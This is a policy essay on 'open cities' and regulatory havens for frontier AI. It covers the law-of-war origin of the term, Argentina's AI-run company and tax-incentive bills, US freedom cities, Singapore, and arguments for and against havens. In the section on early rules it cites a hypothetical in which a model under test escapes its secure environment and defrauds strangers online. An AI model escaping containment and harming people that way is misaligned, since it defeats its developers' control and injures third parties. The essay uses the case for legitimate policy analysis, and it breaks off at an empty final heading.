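# Open cities and regulatory havens for frontier AI

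## What an open city for AI would be, and which rules it would remove

An open city for AI is a city, zone or country that promises not to regulate the developers of the most capable AI systems if they set up there. Its government hopes to gain investment, data centres and skilled staff, and in return gives up its say over how those companies build and test their systems. An open city is the extreme form of a regulatory haven, which is any jurisdiction that offers lighter rules than others to attract an activity, because it offers to have no AI rules at all. President Javier Milei is pitching Argentina as a haven of this sort, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Regulation-free AI haven pitched by Milei* (2026). Campaigners in the United States want "freedom cities", new cities on federal land with exemptions from some federal and state rules.

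### The term in the law of war

The term "open city" comes from the law of war. Hackworth, the US State Department's legal adviser in 1943, defined it in *The Legal Adviser (Hackworth) to the Secretary of State* as an undefended place, and wrote that recognising a place as an open city only relieves it from attack and bombardment. He relied on Article 25 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which prohibits attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns, villages, dwellings and buildings.

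Article 25 does not define "undefended". Adam Roberts, writing for the Crimes of War website, explains that on a broad reading, a town deep in the interior and full of armaments factories would count as undefended if it had no fortifications and no active garrison. Military planners, especially airmen, generally rejected that reading. Under the much narrower reading that prevailed, a town in the war zone may not be bombed or shelled once it has declared that the enemy's army can enter without resistance.

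Article 59 of the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the United Nations' *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), sets out the narrow reading in detail, under the name "non-defended locality". The place must be inhabited, near the fighting and open for occupation, and it must meet four conditions:

- all combatants, mobile weapons and mobile military equipment have left;
- nobody makes hostile use of fixed military installations;
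- neither the authorities nor the population commit hostile acts;
- nobody there carries on activities in support of military operations.

Police may stay to keep order. The declaration goes to the enemy and must describe the limits of the place as precisely as possible. The enemy must acknowledge it. If the place doesn't meet the conditions, the enemy must say so at once. Otherwise, it must treat the place accordingly. The status lapses when the place stops meeting the conditions. A summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that a formal agreement between the two sides is not strictly necessary but is safer.

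Manila and Rome, decades before Article 59, show why it is safer. The day before Manila was declared open, a diarist there concluded that open-city status would bring "immunity of a sort, if it pleases the enemy" (Philippine Diary Project, *December 25 1941*, 1941). On 26 December General Douglas MacArthur, the US Army commander in the Far East, declared the city open and "without the characteristics of a military objective". Radio Tokyo acknowledged the broadcasts that night, according to ibiblio's *The End of an Era*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. The Japanese army in the Philippines did not receive official word until the 28th or later, after Japanese aircraft had bombed the port area on two successive days. John W. Whitman, a retired US Army officer writing for HistoryNet, puts the civilian toll at 40 dead and 150 wounded.

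It is unclear whether Japan broke the rule. The Wairarapa Times-Age (1941), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that attacks on "war objectives" would continue despite the American declaration. Another press report from those days, held by the National Library of New Zealand, said Manila would count as open only if the Filipino army first stopped resisting and cooperated with the Japanese. The Americans also kept using the city. HistoryNet describes truck convoys, nightly supply ships and 300,000 gallons of fuel that left by barge for US submarines, while banners on the city hall announced "Open City" and "No Shooting". A rear headquarters stayed until 31 December. The Army's official historian found it hard to see how Manila could have been an open city in those days, but violating an open city was the first specification in the later war-crimes charge against the Japanese commander, General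 Masaharu Homma.

Rome's difficulty was getting the Allies to recognise it as an open city. The Italian government declared it open on 14 August 1943, after heavy Allied raids, but the British had already decided against an agreement. On 4 August, Churchill (1943) warned in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt* that the world would see an agreement as a success for the new Italian government and as proof of a patched-up peace. Hackworth also saw a practical problem. Rome was an important railway centre, and if the Allies recognised it as open, they could not later move troops through it without being accused of breaking the agreement. He added that Italy had run military operations from the city while it was confident of winning, and offered to open it when it had "little to lose and much to gain".

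Italy did much to qualify Rome as an open city. By 26 August it had reported, through the Vatican, that it had dismantled the city's defences and ordered the anti-aircraft batteries not to fire, that the Italian and German high commands were leaving, and that military traffic would only pass through the city by rail. In November the US Secretary of State, Hull, sent Roosevelt a draft letter to the Pope recognising Rome as open, provided Germany did the same and the Allies kept full transit rights (*The Secretary of State to the President*). According to a pencilled note on the file copy, Roosevelt talked to the British and then advised against sending it. Allied bombers returned to Rome repeatedly until March 1944. Roberts recounts that in June the German command asked the Allies to confirm the city's status, then declared it open unilaterally and surrendered it.

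### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

An open city for AI would make the same kind of promise. An authority gives up a power within a boundary and hopes that others will act differently as a result, but it can bind only itself. A haven can repeal its own AI rules by decree, but the European Commission or a court in California will still decide for itself how to treat a company that operates there. Conduct inside the boundary matters too. Manila was still supplying an army despite the banner on its city hall, and a laboratory in a haven still has ties to France if it sells to customers in Paris. Hackworth's remark about timing also applies, since a country with no frontier developers gives up very little when it promises to leave them alone.

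Article 59 also reserves the declaration to the "appropriate authorities" of a party to the conflict. From 1977, Japanese activists urged municipalities to declare themselves defenceless in advance. The government answered that Japan was not at war, and that in a war the national government would have to approve such a declaration. A mayor who declared a city free of national AI law could expect a similar answer.

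The analogy fails in more important respects. Article 59 places a duty on the enemy, but no treaty places a comparable duty on foreign AI regulators. The side that declares an open city asks its adversary not to attack, whereas an AI haven promises to restrain its own regulators and could break that promise itself. The biggest difference is that open-city status exists to protect the city's residents, while an exemption from AI rules protects developers and deprives residents of whatever safety the rules would have given them.

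The term "open city" has no settled meaning in AI law, so a government that uses it still has to spell out which rules it is waiving, for whom and for how long. Roberts notes that after the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, the UN refugee agency gave the name "open cities" to an unrelated scheme that rewarded Bosnian districts for committing to the return of displaced minorities.

### Free ports, zones, charter cities and sandboxes

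Governments have long exempted particular places from some of their laws, and promoters of AI havens borrow from these earlier arrangements. The table compares the usual form of each.

| Arrangement | Who grants it | What it waives | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free port | The national government or ruler | Customs duties and trade taxes on goods | Customs and port authorities |
| Special economic zone | The national government, usually by statute | Some tax, customs or business rules inside a marked area | A zone authority, under a state that keeps sovereignty |
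| Charter city | The national government, by a law that hands over wide powers | Much of national commercial and regulatory law, which the city replaces with its own | The city's own administration, sometimes with a private operator |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator, or a legislature acting through one | Named rules, for named firms, for a limited time | The regulator, throughout |
| Open city for AI | Whoever holds the power to make AI rules, usually the national government | All AI-specific rules, and possibly more | Nobody, so far as AI is concerned |

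Advocates of new cities often cite Dubai as an example of a free port. According to Tomas Pueyo's *The Cold Start Problem of New Cities & States*, in the early 1900s Dubai enlarged its creek, provided free warehouse space, abolished trade taxes and guaranteed the security of trading ships. Only abolishing the taxes removed a burden, while the other three measures were things the ruler provided, so Dubai is a weaker precedent for simple deregulation than it first appears.

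A charter city also differs from an open city, though both are commonly described as offering "freedom". Its founders want to write better laws than the host country has, while an open city for AI would remove laws without replacing them. A regulatory sandbox differs even more, because it lets firms experiment under a regulator's supervision, which an open city would end. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm in a sandbox works to a plan agreed with the authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm to third parties.

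### What a developer could move

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on frontier developers covers those who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25, a tenth as many, poses "systemic risk".

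Such a company is usually spread across several places. Its legal seat is the address in the company register, which determines which company law governs it and affects where it pays tax. A company can sometimes move its seat with little more than paperwork. Its researchers live where they and their families are willing to live, and the employment, immigration and whistleblower protection laws of those places apply to them. Its compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run its models, needs land, electricity and permits, and is subject to planning law and export controls on advanced chips. Its customers may be anywhere, and the company is subject to the consumer, privacy and product laws of the countries where they live.

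A haven may attract one part of an AI company's business and none of the others. Milei's pitch, as the Altoona Mirror describes it, is for data centres, which residents and policymakers in the United States and Europe are fighting. If he gets one, a company registered in Delaware, with researchers in San Francisco and customers in Germany, could train a model in Patagonia. Argentina could exempt the data centre and the work inside it, but the company would still answer to Delaware, California and the EU for the rest.

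### The rules in question

The laws that single out frontier developers make a short list, as of autumn 2026.

- **The EU AI Act.** Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law of July 2026 postponed a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
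- **California's SB 53.** In force since January 2026, it makes developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish a safety framework and keep to it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.
- **New York's RAISE Act.** It makes similar demands, with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so for now it is a rule that developers can see coming.
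- **Illinois's SB 315.** This is a third state measure on frontier AI.

On 29 September 2026, US President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so it contains no rules for a haven to waive.

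General law may constrain AI developers more than any of these rules. Copyright law governs the copying of books, music and images for training, privacy law governs the personal data in training sets and users' conversations, and liability law determines who pays when a system injures someone. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A promise of "no AI regulation" does not on its face waive any of these laws, because negligence and copyright law are not AI regulation. A government that meant to waive them would have to say so and tell its residents that they could no longer sue.

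A government can remove only its own laws, and every statute on the list belongs to the EU or an American state, so a haven in South America cannot repeal SB 53. It can relax its own copyright, privacy and liability laws, and it can promise never to pass an AI act. If the country has no frontier AI statute, most of its offer therefore concerns laws it might otherwise pass later.

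## Who has proposed a haven, and on what terms

Nobody appears to have offered a haven for AI under the name "open city" or "AI sanctuary city". Milei speaks of leaving AI free, and the American campaigners speak of freedom cities. The slogans are similar, but Argentina's government has promised a whole country without AI rules, while the American campaigners mostly have other industries in mind.

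### Argentina's three promises

Milei and Federico Sturzenegger, his minister of deregulation, set out their offer in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026. The government would not regulate AI, and it would let AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, run companies. It would also keep taxes low and let companies choose which corporate law applies to them. They wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for sail. The offer covers all of Argentina, though, and data-centre investors are looking mainly at Patagonia, in the far south.

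Of the terms Argentina offers, the promise not to regulate AI has the least legal backing. Milei took his pitch to the UN in September, and in October he told the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence" (ABC News, *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*, 2026, an Associated Press report). That statement tells investors what he intends, but it isn't law. The rest of the offer is in two bills. As the Argentine press describes them, neither forbids a later government to regulate AI, though a 30-year stability clause in one of them comes closest. Argentina has no statute on frontier AI, so the speech didn't change the rules a developer would face there.

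### The company-law bill

The plan for AI-run companies is part of a 277-article bill that would replace Argentina's 1972 company law. The government sent the bill to the Senate on 1 June, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. Article 14 would create the "automated company". The definition, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers companies that do their business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees or other human staff for their ordinary operation. An automated company would be liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause.

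An official close to Sturzenegger gave elDiarioAR the example of someone who writes a program that produces news articles and sets it up as a company. A newspaper then hires the company to write articles. If an article does damage, the company pays out of what it owns, but the official did not explain what happens if it owns very little.

iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that under the bill, the company would hold the rights and debts, as companies do now, and the software would hold none. It is therefore not quite right to say, as some critics do, that the bill gives AI legal personality. The bill would change who may manage a company. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text even allowed a board of directors made up of AI agents.

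The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which govern themselves and share profits by rules written in code. Members could hold their stakes as crypto tokens. A company that uses the same technology only to keep records would not count as a DAO.

This bill would also let companies submit their internal disputes to foreign law or international commercial law. Shareholders of an Argentine company could, for example, settle a dispute with its directors under Delaware law. Someone injured by the company would presumably still sue under Argentine law, since their claim is not an internal dispute.

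Supporters and opponents both exaggerate how new the automated company is. The official told elDiarioAR that Argentina would be a pioneer if it adopted such a law nationally. *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) reported that experts who spoke to the news agency EFE called the plan a leap into the void without precedent in the world. But the official also pointed to laws on automated companies in Wyoming and Vermont, and elDiarioAR adds that the Marshall Islands, a sovereign state, has its own model.

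The Financial Times article also drew a reply in the same newspaper from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, which Ámbito's *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial* recounts. Harari argued that it would be hard to deter AI-run companies from breaking the law, because the heaviest penalty is prison and prison means nothing to an AI. Sturzenegger answered in the Senate that there was no reason to think AI would be less safe than a human. This didn't address Harari's objection, which was about deterrence, not how often an AI goes wrong. Sturzenegger also said he did not know whether the idea would work, but thought it worth trying because success could lead to development that nobody had imagined.

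Other specialists Ámbito interviewed wanted a more detailed text. One of them, Hugo Delboy, asked for audit standards, testing protocols, limits on autonomy, liability insurance and a way to switch the agents off. If the Senate adopted that list, Argentina's AI rules would be fairly demanding.

The automated company matters little to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, so neither could register as one under the original definition. They might benefit indirectly if many automated companies set up in Argentina and bought access to their models.

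The bill has made little progress. Sturzenegger defended it before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June and met objections over liability, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee did not issue the opinion needed to send the bill to the full Senate. On 11 August, *Senado* (Ybarra 2026) reported that the ruling party had revived the bill and resumed the committee debate.

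The government decided to change the provisions on automated companies in response to the objections, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party in the Senate, said in August that the government would require humans to take responsibility for these companies. A company could still operate without employees, but a prosecutor would have a person to pursue, which partly answers Harari.

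The government has put other parts of the reform into force without waiting for Congress. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) describes a resolution by the companies regulator, the Inspección General de Justicia. The resolution simplifies registration, accepts an electronic address as a company's domicile and lets a company pursue unrelated lines of business. It also lets founders contribute capital in crypto-assets. None of the changes Ámbito describes allows an AI agent to run a company.

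Congress is unlikely to take up the bill before March 2027. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists the eleven items the government chose for the special sessions of December 2026, and the bill is not among them. On 3 December the government added two more bills but again left out the company law. Perfil's *Milei sumó a extraordinarias dos proyectos de aliados clave* (2026) noted that those two could not have advanced until March without the decree that added them. Without a similar decree, the company law presumably has to wait until March too.

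### The tax cut for billion-dollar projects

Low tax is the promise closest to becoming law. It takes the form of an incentive scheme for large investments in new industries, which Argentines call the Súper RIGI because it extends an existing scheme, the RIGI. A project must involve an investment of at least $1 billion, and the investor must spend a fifth of the money in the first two years. Río Negro's *Ley de Cabotaje y Súper RIGI* (2026) gives the main benefits:

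- corporate income tax at 15%, compared with 25% under the existing scheme;
- tax on dividends at 7%, falling to 3.5% from the fourth year;
- employer contributions at 10% for new jobs;
- exemption from import duties, export duties and stamp tax, with a cap of 0.5% on the provincial tax on turnover;
- free use of the foreign currency that the project earns from exports, at 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 100% in the third;
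- a guarantee of stable rules for 30 years.

A company with a $100 million profit would pay $15 million in income tax instead of $25 million. If it distributed the remaining $85 million, the dividend tax would be about $6 million in the early years and about $3 million later. The currency rule could matter as much to a foreign investor as the tax rate, because Argentine governments have repeatedly restricted companies' access to dollars.

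The scheme covers AI and other industries, including lithium and uranium processing, biotechnology, batteries, green hydrogen, electric vehicles, small nuclear reactors and semiconductors. In AI, it suits data centre owners better than model developers. It applies to companies that investors set up for a single project, so a developer that built a data centre in Patagonia would presumably pay the 15% rate only on that project's earnings, not on its worldwide profits. A developer that rented the machines would not benefit directly, although the data centre's owner might pass on some of the saving.

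The scheme also waives no AI rules. It offers tax, customs and currency benefits, which a solar-panel factory could get on the same terms. Milei's opponents have focused on who might profit from it. Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, has met Milei and other officials. In May, opposition deputies asked whether the government was negotiating to bring Palantir's technology into state agencies or give the company access to public databases, according to Perfil's *Qué dicen la Ley de cabotaje y el Super RIGI* (2026).

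ABC News reported on 2 November that the scheme did not require companies to reserve computing capacity for Argentines or disclose their energy and water use. Senate committees have since added some obligations. According to Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto*, the version they approved on 20 November requires investors to commit at least 20% of the investment to local suppliers, if these can match the market on price and quality. It also requires a sworn declaration from investors, backed by a technical study, that the project will not endanger natural resources or overload power, water and transport networks.

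Projects that use a great deal of electricity, as data centres do, must show that they can connect to the grid, according to El Destape's *La Libertad Avanza maquilló el dictamen del Súper RIGI*, a hostile account that regards the changes as cosmetic. It also reports that the new text allows some projects in existing industries, if they use different technology and exceed the scale the sector has reached so far. The government will settle the details in implementing rules, which leaves it wide discretion over which projects qualify.

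For a $1 billion project, the maximum fine for breaking the terms rises from $6 million to $20 million, or 2% of the investment. A project with a yearly profit of $200 million would save $20 million in tax every year, so the fine alone may not deter a profitable company. None of the additions that the Argentine press describes concerns the safety of AI models. They came from bargaining with allied parties, which had held up the bill since September to get more protection for domestic suppliers and against imports.

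The lower house had already approved an earlier version. *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre* (Balza, 2026) dates that vote to June, while Perfil dates it to mid-July. Because the Senate committees changed the text, the full Senate must approve it and the lower house must then vote again. ANDigital's *Presupuesto 2027, reforma electoral y RIGI* (2026) reported that both chambers planned their main sessions for 14 to 18 December. As of 4 December, the lower house intended to take up the scheme on Thursday the 17th, which leaves the Senate only a few days that week to pass it first. The special sessions end on 31 December.

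### Freedom cities in the United States

Donald Trump called for up to ten freedom cities in March 2023, while campaigning to return to the presidency. *Build the Presidio Freedom City* (Lutter and Mason, 2025) summarises the cities' purposes as developing emerging technologies, reviving American manufacturing and making housing cheaper for families. AI can count as an emerging technology, but Trump himself singled out flying cars.

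Mark Lutter, who founded the non-profit Charter Cities Institute, and Jeffrey Mason published their proposal three days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. They blamed urban mismanagement and burdensome regulation for stifling American innovation, and proposed a freedom city in the Presidio, a former army base beside the Golden Gate Bridge that is now a park. Of all the proposed sites, this one would require the least of AI developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and their staff could commute. But the city's shortage of housing and building land affects every industry there, so a plan to relieve it is not specifically an AI policy.

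The Freedom Cities Coalition, which campaigns for the idea alongside the Frontier Foundation, has closer links to biotechnology. Its members include Trey Goff, chief of staff of Próspera, a charter city on a Honduran island. Goff told WIRED that construction companies in a freedom city could bypass environmental review, according to heise online's *Unregulated tech tests*. Minicircle, a gene-therapy start-up based in Próspera, has funding from Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One of its founders told WIRED that he would like to see a "city of longevity" where everyone receives gene therapy.

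heise online names other companies that could benefit. SpaceX, Tesla and the weapons maker Anduril depend on autonomous systems, which US regulators control, and Altman has a stake in Oklo, a nuclear company that needs government approval for its reactors. AI providers come last, with the remark that they could gain from handling data and resources freely. That is heise's own inference and not a demand that it attributes to the campaign.

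AI comes last for a good reason. A company that wants to sell a gene therapy or build a reactor in the United States must first get a federal agency's permission, which can take years, so an exemption would be very valuable immediately. No federal agency licenses the training of an AI model, and developers can comply with state laws on frontier AI without pausing training. A freedom city could still offer a developer quick permits for a data centre and its power station, but it would do so by waiving building and environmental rules rather than AI rules.

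No freedom city exists yet. When heise wrote, it was unclear how far the campaign's talks with the White House had got.

### Singapore and San Jose

Some governments court AI companies without promising to leave them unregulated. Singapore's national AI strategy of December 2023 set a target of 15,000 AI specialists, about three times the number it had. The 2024 budget added more than S$1 billion over five years for computing, talent and industry. The government has preferred voluntary guidance, including on generative AI, to a general AI act, and it supports AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their systems. But its data protection law applies to AI companies as it does to others, and in 2024 parliament banned manipulated images and recordings of candidates during elections.

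Singapore has also removed one legal obstacle that matters to frontier developers. Its Copyright Act of 2021 lets companies copy works for computational analysis, including training models for profit. They must have lawful access to the works, so the exception would not cover training on books that a developer knew were pirated, as in the claims that Anthropic settled. Unlike a speech to the US Chamber of Commerce, the exception is law that developers can plan around and cite in court.

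San Jose, the largest city in Silicon Valley, has less legal authority than Singapore and offers less. It gives small grants to AI start-ups and has worked with the local utility, PG&E, to bring electricity to data centres sooner. It can also buy AI developers' products, and it is close to the people they want to hire. The city founded the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that share policies for buying and using AI responsibly. As a Californian city, it cannot exempt a developer from SB 53.

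### The proposals compared

The table gives the position as of 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Author and date | Territory | Rules waived | Inducements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI regulation | Milei and Sturzenegger, June 2026 | All of Argentina | Future AI rules; no existing law named | Freedom from AI-specific rules | A political promise, not in either bill |
| AI-run companies | Argentine government, June 2026 | All of Argentina | The need for human staff and, in the original text, human directors | Liability limited to company assets; foreign law for internal disputes | In a Senate committee; not on the December agenda |
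| Súper RIGI | Argentine government, 2026 | All of Argentina | Some tax, customs and currency rules; no AI rules | 15% income tax for projects of $1 billion or more | Lower house passed an earlier text; Senate vote and second lower-house vote due in December |
| Freedom cities | Trump, March 2023 | Up to ten sites on federal land | Some federal and state rules, not yet specified | Land for new industry and housing | None exists |
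| Presidio freedom city | Lutter and Mason, January 2025 | A former army base in San Francisco | Regulation that holds back building and innovation | Land close to existing AI companies | A proposal only |
| Freedom Cities Coalition | Goff and other campaigners, by 2025 | New US cities | Environmental review; limits on biotechnology, nuclear power and autonomous systems | Faster building and testing | Lobbying; outcome of White House talks unclear |
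| Singapore | National government, from 2021 | All of Singapore | Copyright limits on computational analysis | Public money, computing, training and testing tools | In operation, with rules |
| San Jose | City government | The city | None | Small grants and help with electricity | In operation, under Californian law |

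## The case for a haven, with and without safety conditions

Supporters of AI havens rely on six main arguments:

- early rules lock in mistakes;
- governments improve when companies and people can leave;
- one place with different rules produces evidence;
- strict rules protect large companies from new competitors;
- a poorer country can attract capital and skills;
- a friendly democracy is a better host for AI development than a rival.

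Milei's offer comes without safety conditions. Other proposals would relax some rules for developers in return for audits, incident reports or supervision. The arguments about mistakes, evidence and democratic hosts support only a haven with conditions like these. The other three arguments are compatible with an unconditional haven, but none of them gives a strong reason to waive AI rules in particular.

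### Rules that come too early

Nobody yet knows what advanced AI will be able to do, so legislators who regulate it now have to guess. Once a law is in force, companies and agencies organise their work around it, which makes a wrong guess hard to correct. On this view, a government should wait until it knows more, and a haven lets development continue in the meantime. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that people will not truly understand the effects of advanced AI until someone builds it. He also warned that the effects of regulating model development may be impossible to undo.

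Legislators have already guessed wrong about how to identify frontier models. They have often set thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) points out that developers then began to train models further after the main run, which produced reasoning models. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were among the most capable.

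But waiting can also make mistakes hard to reverse. Deirdre Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Collingridge dilemma: if regulators wait too long, a technology becomes so embedded in society and the economy that they can no longer easily control it. Early laws are also less permanent than the argument assumes. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

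Howard wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses of AI and to require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He would have left development unregulated because, in his view, a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. Ball gives a hypothetical case that challenges this distinction, in which a model under test escapes from its secure environment and starts defrauding strangers online. No customer has used the model, yet Ball thinks few people would dispute that its developer should face liability.

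The argument gives governments a good reason to write rules that expire or are easy to amend, but it also counts against a long promise to have no rules. Argentina's investment bill would guarantee investors stable terms for 30 years. A government that gave AI developers a guarantee that long would be guessing about the technology as much as one that regulated it. A temporary waiver with a review date fits the argument much better, as does adapting old law. Jakub Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, notes that many transport rules assume a human driver, and suggests that self-driving cars need new standards rather than none.

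### Governments that can lose companies

Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, a July 2025 essay, argues that competition for companies should improve governments, just as having a Burger King across the street makes McDonald's serve its customers better. The essay therefore welcomes countries that act as "flags of convenience" for AI, a term from shipping, where owners register vessels in a foreign country to get lighter rules, lower taxes and more favourable labour laws. By its figures, the United States registered half the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57% today, while Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong together have more than half. It warns that AI could also move abroad if the US government starts to license it.

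The restaurant comparison is weak because diners eat the meals they choose, while other people have to live with what a developer builds in its chosen haven. Competition for developers therefore rewards whatever developers like. That may be a faster permit or a clearer statute, which harms nobody, or the removal of a protection that residents wanted. The shipping figures have the same weakness. They show that owners changed registers, which does not establish that the new registers governed ships better.

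Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argues that the United States produced far more global technology companies than Europe because it regulated the early internet lightly while European countries regulated it heavily. Kraus answers that most major EU technology laws came long after the American companies had become dominant. He finds Cruz more convincing when he says that European companies have to deal with 27 national regimes wherever EU-wide law is missing. That complicates the case for governments competing through different rules, since the differences add costs for a company that wants to sell everywhere.

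The four countries that the Human Progress essay recommends compete mainly on advantages other than a lack of AI rules. The essay calls Singapore the most advanced option and praises its legal protections, infrastructure, universities and research grants. Estonia belongs to the EU, so the AI Act applies there, and the essay counts compliance with EU privacy law among the country's attractions. The United Arab Emirates and El Salvador offer very low taxes.

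The threat of losing companies probably pushes governments to cut delay and duplicated paperwork, whether or not a haven imposes safety conditions. But this is a better argument for copying Singapore's administration than for abolishing AI law.

### Evidence from different rules

If every place has the same rules, nobody can compare the benefits and drawbacks of those rules with those of different ones. If one place has different rules, other governments can watch what happens and copy what works. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called the American states "laboratories of democracy" for this reason at a debate in December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia was defending the right of states to regulate AI more. His own proposal would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents to the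 state and protect whistleblowers.

An experiment also needs someone to measure the result. Regulatory sandboxes began as an imitation of drug trials, according to Ahern, who credits the idea to Sir Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016 for new financial technology. In a drug trial, doctors choose the participants, limit the dose and record the side effects. A haven that promised to leave developers alone would have no one to do this. Its government could count the investment it attracted, but it would hear about a dangerous failure inside a laboratory only if the developer chose to report it.

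The worst harms are also rare, so a clean record would prove little. If an unregulated developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one. The haven's supporters would take those years as proof that the rules elsewhere were unnecessary.

Even supervised sandboxes have produced less evidence than their supporters hoped. Ahern finds little empirical research on whether they work. Some studies link the opening of a fintech sandbox with more venture investment, but policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increased competition. Neither finding is much evidence about safety. Still, a regulator can learn something from a test if it sets the terms and collects the results, so the argument from evidence supports a haven only if developers must report what happens there.

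### Protection for large companies

Howard's main objection to strict rules was that they would entrench the companies already in the lead. If a developer needed a licence to build a model as good as the best available, newcomers would have to ask permission to compete, and the established companies would try to influence the licensing board. He noted that many of the people who wrote a 2023 white paper in favour of regulating frontier AI had connections to OpenAI and Google. Human Progress suspects that Sam Altman had the same motive when he told the US Senate in 2023 that AI posed risks on the scale of nuclear weapons. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a narrower version of the argument at the debate with Fiefia. He said that inconsistent state rules would cost small businesses the most, and that some might withdraw their services from states where compliance was too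 difficult.

Some survey evidence suggests that small companies find regulation burdensome. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of developers in the United States. The gap is real but not enormous, and the companies were reporting their own delays to a lobby group.

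However, the recent American bills on frontier AI mostly leave small companies out. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fiefia's bill in Utah had the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on companies that earn at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Ball objects that a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time, because computing gets cheaper and more of them can afford large training runs. This is a fair criticism of a threshold based on computing alone, but a revenue test largely avoids the problem, since cheaper chips don't by themselves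 raise a small company's revenue.

A haven would probably not help newcomers either. Argentina's tax scheme starts at $1 billion, which excludes almost every start-up. Howard's essay lists advantages that large companies would keep even without regulation, including more data, more users and better models for building the next ones. He still makes a strong case against licensing and for exempting small companies, but a legislature can adopt both policies at home.

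### What a poorer country could gain

AI companies put most of their money and researchers in a few rich places. A poorer country can't match the universities of California or the subsidies of a Gulf state, but it can offer low taxes and freedom from rules. It has no frontier developers of its own, so it seems to give up little by making this offer, and it could gain investment and skills it wouldn't otherwise get. Human Progress recommends El Salvador on these grounds, citing its zero tax on technology companies and its low running costs.

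A poorer country also has a practical reason to prefer an unconditional haven. Ahern, citing World Bank research, notes that sandboxes need a lot of staff and expertise for the few companies they help. A ministry with few AI specialists might run a sandbox badly, whereas leaving companies alone requires no staff or expertise.

The country's gains depend on which part of the business comes. A data centre can bring construction work, tax revenue and export earnings, but no researchers. The Human Progress essay calls El Salvador's tax incentives the boldest of the four havens it covers, but describes the country's AI industry as less mature than the others.

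The bigger problem is that low taxes and a promise not to regulate AI are separate offers. Argentina's investment scheme would give a data centre the same tax cut even if Congress passed an AI safety law. A country could therefore compete for investment while keeping its power to regulate, which it may want later if an AI system injures its residents. It could also ask for something in return, as Argentine senators did when they added a quota for local suppliers. So the argument is a reasonable one for tax incentives, with or without safety conditions. It would justify a promise to have no AI rules only if that promise attracted companies that the tax cut would not.

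### A friendly host instead of a rival

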